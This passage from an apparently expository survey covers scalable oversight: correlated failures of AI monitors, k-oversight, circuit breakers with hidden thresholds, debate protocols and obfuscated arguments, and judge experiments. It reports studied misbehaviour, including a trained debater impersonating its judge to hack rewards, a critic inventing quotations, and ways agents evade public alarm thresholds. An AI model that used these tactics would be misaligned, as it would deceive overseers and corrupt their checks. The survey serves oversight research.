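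Using monitors from different companies helps less than one might expect. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 points more often than two average models. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). These results weaken the proposal for separately developed guardians, which relies on different organisations producing different faults. They also cast doubt on Negozio's assumption that honest superintelligences err independently.

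Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more varied. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% to their 68.0%. Adding weaker monitors helps only if they are accurate enough, and they may not be when the system they monitor is far stronger.

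Separate development would probably make more difference if the developers also chose different training texts and gave the monitors different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a study of monitors that approve actions, in which every reliable way of fooling them used a shared source of evidence. Waites' division of roles applies this idea by giving the Corroborator and the Critic different information. But all his agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so a misconception common to that family could pass both checks. He also didn't compare his system with a single agent doing everything.

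### Counting who could have prevented the harm

A monitor that notices a problem also needs the power to stop it. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count the agents with that power and do not study detection. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the path to that outcome, it had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A decision process has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can reach.

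In their first example, three factories share three lakes. The factories act in order, and each must dump one load of waste into one of two lakes: the first into A or B, the second into B or C, and the third into C or A. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, the third must use a lake that already has a load, and fish die. Neither of the other two could have guaranteed safety earlier, because the outcome also depended on factories that had yet to act. Nobody is responsible, so the process lacks even 1-oversight. If one company runs the second and third factories, it can always use the two lakes that the first left clean, which gives the process 1-oversight.

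The second example has six factories, two for each pair of lakes, and it takes four loads to kill a lake. An agent called Pink controls one factory for each pair of lakes and acts first. Purple controls the other three. If Pink puts one load in each lake, no lake can end up with more than three, because only two of Purple's factories border any one lake. Purple can also protect the fish by adding one load to each lake, because no lake will have more than two loads when Purple acts, whatever Pink does. Fish die only if both agents fail, so the process has 2-oversight.

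With 2-oversight, one rogue agent can't cause the harm alone, because the other can still prevent it. In general, k-oversight withstands k − 1 rogue agents, even if they work together:

| Level | Rogue agents it withstands |
|---|---|
| 1-oversight | 0 |
| 2-oversight | 1 |
| 3-oversight | 2 |
| k-oversight | k − 1 |

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. In the example with three factories, no division of control among the owners achieves 2-oversight.

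Majority voting doesn't provide this protection. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents voting on whether to spare a cat. If all three vote to kill it, no agent could have saved it by changing its own vote alone, so none is responsible as Mohsen and Naumov define the term. The same is true of AI guardians that approve actions by majority. Giving each of k guardians a veto would provide k-oversight, but it would also block more harmless actions.

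The guarantee depends on agents using their power correctly. They have to know which outcomes are harmful and see what the others have done. If Pink and Purple rely on the same faulty map of the lakes, both can fail at the same time.

### Monitoring a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want to monitor entire networks of agents. They think general intelligence might first emerge from many specialised agents that trade skills, in which case inspecting each agent alone could miss what the group can do. Their proposal has four layers of defence: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

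In the monitoring layer, automated tools track transactions, computing power and information flows in real time, because the agents may interact too quickly for people to keep up. The tools look for concentrations of power and for groups of agents whose combined ability jumps. Independent human overseers can investigate and intervene. Other teams attack the market to find its weaknesses, and investigators use detailed logs to trace an incident to its cause.

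A flag can trigger a "circuit breaker", which starts with measures such as higher transaction costs or limits on how often an agent may act, and can escalate to a general pause. Full activity resumes once somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The triggers would be hidden and change over time. If the threshold for an alarm were public, say 1,000 transactions a minute, a harmful agent could stop at 999. Hiding the limit makes this harder, but also makes a harmless agent more likely to cross it by accident.

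Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they expect the layers to be robust together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Measurements of AI judges make uncorrelated failures doubtful wherever several layers rely on similar models. The proposal uses AI judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, AI tools to monitor the market and AI attackers to test it, so a misconception shared by these models could weaken all three. A fixed limit on an agent's computing power can also fail, but it still holds when every model in the market misjudges what the agent is doing.

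## Rewards that make one system expose another

A monitor that notices misconduct may still gain more by not reporting it. Designers can change this by rewarding each system for exposing the other's faults. Debate is the version of this idea with the most developed theory, which shows when competing for the reward would lead idealised systems that only maximise reward to answer honestly.

### The debate game

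Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose the debater that said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

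The debate is a way of training the systems. In later use, a trained system can answer the question without debating it.

In a longer version of the holiday example, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob counters with Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the exchange early could easily choose wrongly, so the debate continues until one debater sees no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and suggests Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument.

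The argument that debate rewards honesty depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend a false claim wherever the opponent attacks it, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If an honest debater can always find that flaw, liars lose, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Checking one leaf of a large tree

Suppose Alice is asked how many prime numbers are below 16. She says seven, but the correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In the method Irving and colleagues describe for such questions, Alice divides the range in half and gives a count for each half. Bob challenges one half, Alice divides that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

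| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Her counts for the halves must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to challenge. If she had said six and counted honestly, every path would have ended at a true claim and Bob would have lost.

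The correct answer depends on all 16 numbers, which are the leaves of a tree of claims, but the judge checks only four additions and one of the numbers. Doubling the length of the list adds one step, so for about a billion numbers the debaters need 30 steps and the judge still checks one number.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater submits a long change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library the live system uses. A human can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

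### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues measure how much debate adds using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

A judge who checks a single answer can handle the problems in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof that the judge can verify quickly. For example, finding an exam timetable without clashes may be very hard, but checking a finished one is easy.

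Other questions have no such proof, as far as anyone knows. To show that White can force a win in a board game, a player must have an answer to every reply, and a list of those answers could be impossibly long. If the game has a reasonable limit on its length, the question belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE too, since a computer can test one number at a time and remember only the running total. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

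Each statement in a debate adds a "there is" (∃) or a "for every" (∀) to the question that the judge helps to answer:

| Statements | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P, problems the judge can solve alone |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

With two statements, Alice wins if she can find an x that makes H accept whatever y Bob chooses. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play produces the right answer. They call this an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result also depends on several assumptions:

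- The debaters play optimally, however much computation this takes.
- The judge makes no mistake about the final step.
- The debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. They can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.
- The question breaks down into steps that the judge can follow.
- The debaters want only to win.

For debate to work in practice, training must also reach the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against lies, and then start losing to liars. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that a system will learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on overseeing such systems.

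### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When Alice miscounted the primes, Bob had to know which half of her count was wrong. He could count the primes among 16 numbers himself, but for a range hundreds of digits long he would need an impossible amount of computation, which the PSPACE theorem assumes he can do.

In 2020, Beth Barnes, a researcher who ran debate experiments, described the obfuscated-arguments problem. A liar can exploit a debate by breaking an easy question into parts so hard that neither debater can tell which part is false.

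In her example, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues develop, two debaters are asked whether a very large number N is prime. N is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast procedure called the Miller–Rabin test that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says that N is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, which is false for exactly one range.

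To win, Bob must choose the right range, then the right tenth of that range, and so on. There is no known efficient way to find the factor, and the security of the RSA encryption system relies on this. If he guesses, his chance of choosing correctly six times in a row is one in a million. If he chooses wrongly in any round, the judge ends up checking a true claim, and Alice wins an argument that both debaters know is wrong.

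In this case Bob could run the Miller–Rabin test in front of the judge. But he won't always have such a proof. For example, an engineer can be confident that a design will fail without knowing which component will break. The judge also can't reject every argument in which Bob finds no flaw, because Bob won't find one in a sound argument either.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one solution, doubly-efficient debate, in 2024. The debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check, so Bob can examine every step while the human still checks very little. But in the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and the debaters could no longer save effort by going straight to the disputed part.

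### Estimating where the flaw might be

In the 2025 proposal for prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument himself.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw then produces a yes or a no with Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
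2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A second random draw selects one of these combinations, and a fixed rule determines what it implies for the original question. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice bet on, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays Bob.
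5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the two debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice's bet is settled by that verdict instead of a draw.

Bob responds to Alice's ten ranges by first giving N no chance of being prime. He then says that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from comparing the two. Suppose she chooses a claim that a human can check and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero. In the original game, she would have won nine times out of ten.

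Bob has to give probabilities for combinations because separate estimates could contradict his first answer. If the ten claims were independent and each was 90% likely to be true, they would all be true 35% of the time. Alice could then profit from the gap between 35% and zero.

An honest Alice is also protected against a dishonest Bob. She follows the subclaim on which his estimate is furthest from the truth, until he contradicts himself or a human judge rejects his estimate. Because the stakes rise, she gains more at that point than she lost earlier.

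The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she knows the answer to every subclaim she raises and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. At least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its supporting claims to be true, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 10.

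For an argument with d layers of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who meets both conditions can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. If η is small enough, an Alice who lies on a tenth of the questions gets at least about a tenth less against that Bob than an honest Alice is guaranteed.

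The limit on a dishonest Alice holds whether or not the argument is stable. Without a stable argument, though, an honest Alice may lose even when she is right, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good answers. It would reject many mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematics and keeping debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

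The theorem may also not carry over to real training. Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. Yet the protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than q, which requires a fair number of subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one. The theorem limits Alice's average payoff over many questions, so she could still get away with some individual lies.

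An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the betting. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob can then win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. If it isn't, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters to the conclusion. They repeat this until they reach a claim a human can judge.

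In the example with 90 studies, suppose Alice says that 60 support the drug, but at most half of the 90 do. At least 15 of her 60 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one if he picks at random. If she instead claimed that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single false claim could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With the limit on ρ set at 4, she would lose for relying on such a fragile argument.

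Bob needs to understand only the argument's structure, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw where he can't find it. But catching a lie reliably can take many runs. With five layers and a ρ of 4, one run has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a lie. About 4,700 runs, each with at most one human judgement, would catch it with 99% probability. Checking the whole tree would take about 9.5 billion judgements if every claim had 99 subclaims.

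This protocol works for the same kinds of problems as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees, which hold for each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's strategy has to respond to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it can only ask humans for verdicts, without access to how humans reach them. For an argument with d layers and a sensitivity of ρ at each, the number of human judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^d. With five layers and 100 indispensable subclaims for every claim, that is on the order of 10 billion judgements. Better debate rules alone can't solve this, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a computer program.

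A debater that always tells the truth may still be unsafe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can pursue hidden objectives and disclose unwanted information through the transcript. For example, a debater choosing among several true arguments could pick the one that reveals a trade secret.

### Competition among differently misaligned AIs

In debate, a system is rewarded for winning. An AI made by a drug company might aim less to win an argument than to influence which drug a doctor prescribes. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that try to influence what a user does, and examines when competition between them serves the user as well as one perfectly aligned AI would.

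They don't require any of the AIs to be aligned. Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' preferences comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to AI number i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. The alignment error ε measures how far the best average is from the user's preferences. Nobody needs to know the weights, as long as they exist.

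In the game, each AI first commits to a rule for how it will talk to the user, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the AIs, which know facts that the user doesn't. After the conversations, the user acts, and each player's reward is the value that player places on the result.

Suppose a doctor has three treatments to choose from, X, Y and Z, and consults two models with different preferences.

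| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Model A | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Model B | −3 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of A and B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Model A prefers X and Model B prefers Z, but their average matches the doctor exactly, so ε is zero. (Collina and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 3 to every value and dividing by 10 would convert these numbers without changing anyone's preferences.)

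Suppose the doctor sees three unlabelled treatments for each patient, and only the models can identify them. She would choose Y without advice if she could tell them apart, but guessing gets her an average of 3.67.

Model A wouldn't help her if it were the only adviser. It can't recommend X every time, because she knows its rule and would avoid whatever it recommended. But it can recommend X in four cases out of nine and Y in the other five. Its advice is then worth (4 × 2 + 5 × 5)/9 = 3.67 to her, the same as guessing, so she has no reason to reject it. If she follows it, Model A gets an average of 5.33, compared with 4 if it told her everything. Model B, on its own, would always recommend Z, and she would accept because Z is worth 4 to her and the other two options average 3.5.

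With both models competing, the doctor chooses Y. If she were going to choose Z, Model A would get 1, but it could get 4 by revealing which treatment is which. If she were going to choose X, Model B would get −3, but it could get 6 by revealing the same thing. The same reasoning covers any mixture of treatments, because the models' average payoff always equals the doctor's. If she is getting less than 5, they are averaging less than 5 too. Full disclosure would raise that average to 5, so at least one of them would gain by disclosing everything. No equilibrium can therefore leave her with less than 5. Once both models disclose everything, neither can benefit by changing its rule alone, because she would still learn the truth from the other.

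Collina and colleagues prove in general that if a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user which action is best, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than they would with that AI.

Their second main result allows for a user who learns only roughly how good each action is. She reports her honest estimates during the conversation and then chooses at random, favouring the actions that look better. The result also requires that the user's knowledge and the AIs' knowledge overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. The bound on the conversation's length is very loose. With three actions and a 1% chance of failure, estimating each action's value to within 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale could take about 6 × 10¹⁶ rounds. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

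In the third, more practical result, the user tests all the AIs and uses only the one that serves her best. She still does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI, and this holds without any assumption about how much an aligned AI could teach her. It holds because an AI whose goals are poorly served by her current choice can offer perfectly aligned service and be selected instead. In the example, Model A's goals are better served if it does this and she chooses Y than if she uses Model B and chooses Z.

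### When the AIs lean the same way

Now replace Model B with Model C, which values X, Y and Z at 7, 2 and 3. Models A and C disagree about Y and Z, but both overvalue X by 5. Their average is (7, 3, 2), which ranks X first. Every other weighting of the two also ranks X first, and adding a constant can't change the order. The smallest possible ε is 3.5, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 5 − 2 × 3.5 = −2. This guarantee doesn't help her, because even the worst treatment gives her 2.

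Competition can fail completely here. Suppose Model A recommends X in four cases out of nine and Y in the rest, while Model C gives no useful information. If the doctor follows the advice, Model A averages 5.33 and Model C averages 4.22. Neither model could do better by switching to another rule, so this is an equilibrium, yet the doctor does no better than guessing. This can happen without any agreement between the models, because their objectives are similar. Adding Model B to the market would restore the guarantee, since Models A and B can each have a weight of one half and Model C a weight of zero.

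Real markets might contain enough opposing preferences. Collina and colleagues point out that each drug has only one manufacturer, so if all the relevant manufacturers offer models, their preferences for their own products could cancel out. They also consider developers who all aim for the user's preferences and miss at random. With enough models, these errors would tend to average out, but an error common to all the models would remain, such as a tendency to flatter users because human raters everywhere reward it. Such common errors are plausible because researchers have found shared mistakes across companies' models, though those studies measured wrong answers and not preferences.

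Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt to represent the user and under 100 reworded prompts to represent the misaligned AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. In a test against real people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. The plain average of the AIs' film ratings did worse than the best single AI, which suggests that the errors weren't scattered evenly around the human view. On opinion-poll questions, weighted averages of different language models also matched human answers better than any single model.

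These results make the condition more believable, but they don't establish it for a real market. In the first two tests, the supposedly different AIs were mostly one model with different instructions. The researchers also measured average error, while the theorem as stated requires a limit on the error for every action. In a separate simulation of a simple version of the game, in which the user picks one AI, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Both the theorems and the simulation concern AIs that each choose their own strategy, and such an equilibrium doesn't rule out several of them changing strategy together.

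## Deciding who is right when the systems disagree

The theorems about debate assume that the judge gets the last step right. That assumption is safe when the last step is checking that 3 × 5 = 15. It is less safe when one system calls a bridge design sound, another says the bridge will crack in cold weather, and the judge knows less about bridges than either. The judge may side with the wrong system, and training would then reward that system for its wrong answer.

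Most versions of the proposal have a person decide who is right. People are slow and expensive, they often already have beliefs about the question, and a fluent speaker can persuade them. A weaker AI model is cheap enough to judge millions of disputes during training. But it tends to repeat its mistakes, so a system in training can find and exploit them by trial and error, which researchers call judge hacking.

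A majority vote can correct one judge's mistake, as long as the judges are right more often than not. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 71% of the time. On a question that fools most people, where each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Voting also helps less when the judges make the same errors.

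The systems could also vote among themselves, as in Negozio's protocol. Two debaters with opposite rewards would each vote for themselves, and in a larger group the biggest bloc wins even if it is wrong. Where a machine can check the answer, developers can replace the judge by running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the known solution. This works for some code and mathematics, but it also accepts right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. No such check exists for most of the questions people would want to ask a superintelligence.

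### When the judge can't see the evidence

The only experiment in the 2018 paper on debate used images instead of language. Irving and colleagues showed two programs images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One program named the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given randomly chosen pixels, this classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When the two programs chose the pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

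The liar did much better under rules that let it win whenever the classifier guessed wrong, without having to name a digit in advance. The honest program then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These lower figures are the fairer comparison, because the classifier was again choosing among all ten digits instead of two. Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest one couldn't prove that a stroke was missing.

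Later experiments replaced the image with a story that takes 20 to 45 minutes to read, using reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters had the full text, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

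### Paying debaters for the judge's confidence

Samuel Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, described his work on the theory and practice of such debates in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. A human judge chooses between two answers and says how confident they are. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, debater A gets a small reward and debater B a small penalty. The judge is supposed to stay at 50% if neither debater has fully made its case, even if one of them argued much better.

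Rewarding debaters for the judge's confidence could teach them to make things up. In Bowman's protocol, the opponent helps guard against this, and debaters must also support factual claims with evidence that the judge can check, such as a quotation, a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.

When Bowman gave the talk, his colleagues had just tested the protocol with human debaters, many of them from the university's debating team. Judges answered about 84% of the QuALITY questions correctly. This was about 10 percentage points better than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancy sessions. But after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

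The experiments with AI debaters were still in progress, but some results have since appeared, including those of Khan, Bowman and colleagues. The project has not yet proven that it can get reliable answers to questions that no human could otherwise answer, which is its larger aim. Bowman said the method fails if people have blind spots that no amount of correction can remove.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

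When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help simply by finding the right passage and quoting it. A judge overseeing a superintelligence might have all the documents and still not understand them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and problems that include images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer, but this is a weak comparison because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. On tasks where the judge could see everything, debate had little or no benefit.

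Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer comparison. In both versions, one model solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic also examines the solution and may agree or disagree before the judge decides. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

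| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

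In the three successful pairings, where judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it is unclear which matters more.

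Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, which fits poorly with a theory in which debate becomes more powerful as the number of exchanges grows. However, these models weren't trained to debate, and rebuttals may matter more during training.

Some judges may do better if the systems cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weakest judge may have found it easier to verify a consensus than to follow a debate. But if both models share an error, or both are hiding something, a consensus gives the judge less information than a debate would.

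### Training against a judge that doesn't learn

The experiments above mostly measure how well a judge does with a given pair of debaters. In training, the debaters also learn what the judge will believe. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One Gemini model solved each problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

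Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near that peak. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key.

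The stability matters more than the two points because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to get this result. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every dispute, because the judge favoured length. A cap of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious objections.

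Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to reply in under 50 words. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, she used many capital letters and accusations, but her accuracy returned almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge. So an extra round can help a weak judge during training.

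In another test, Bob earned rewards for convincing the judge of the truth, as given by the answer key, whether Alice was right or wrong. He improved only slowly at this, but when trained to classify solutions himself, he learned to do it accurately. Bob could therefore learn to recognise the truth, but had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

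### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who already held a view. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

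| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 judges, which is too small to rule out that their accuracy after debate was no better than chance. The AI judges in the table were not instructed to hold a false belief. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 that instruction, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after it read the debate.

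An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), also found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. A lone consultant could persuade judges to abandon correct views. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial view.

Panels helped people more than they helped models. People did best when they voted after the debate, and discussing the verdict before voting didn't improve their results. Among the AI judges, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because they tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and incorrect ones only 8.6%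 of the time. When panels mixed models from different companies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion became useful.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found almost no benefit from panels. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. When the models discussed a case before deciding, no panel did better than its strongest member.

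### Whether persuasion cancels out

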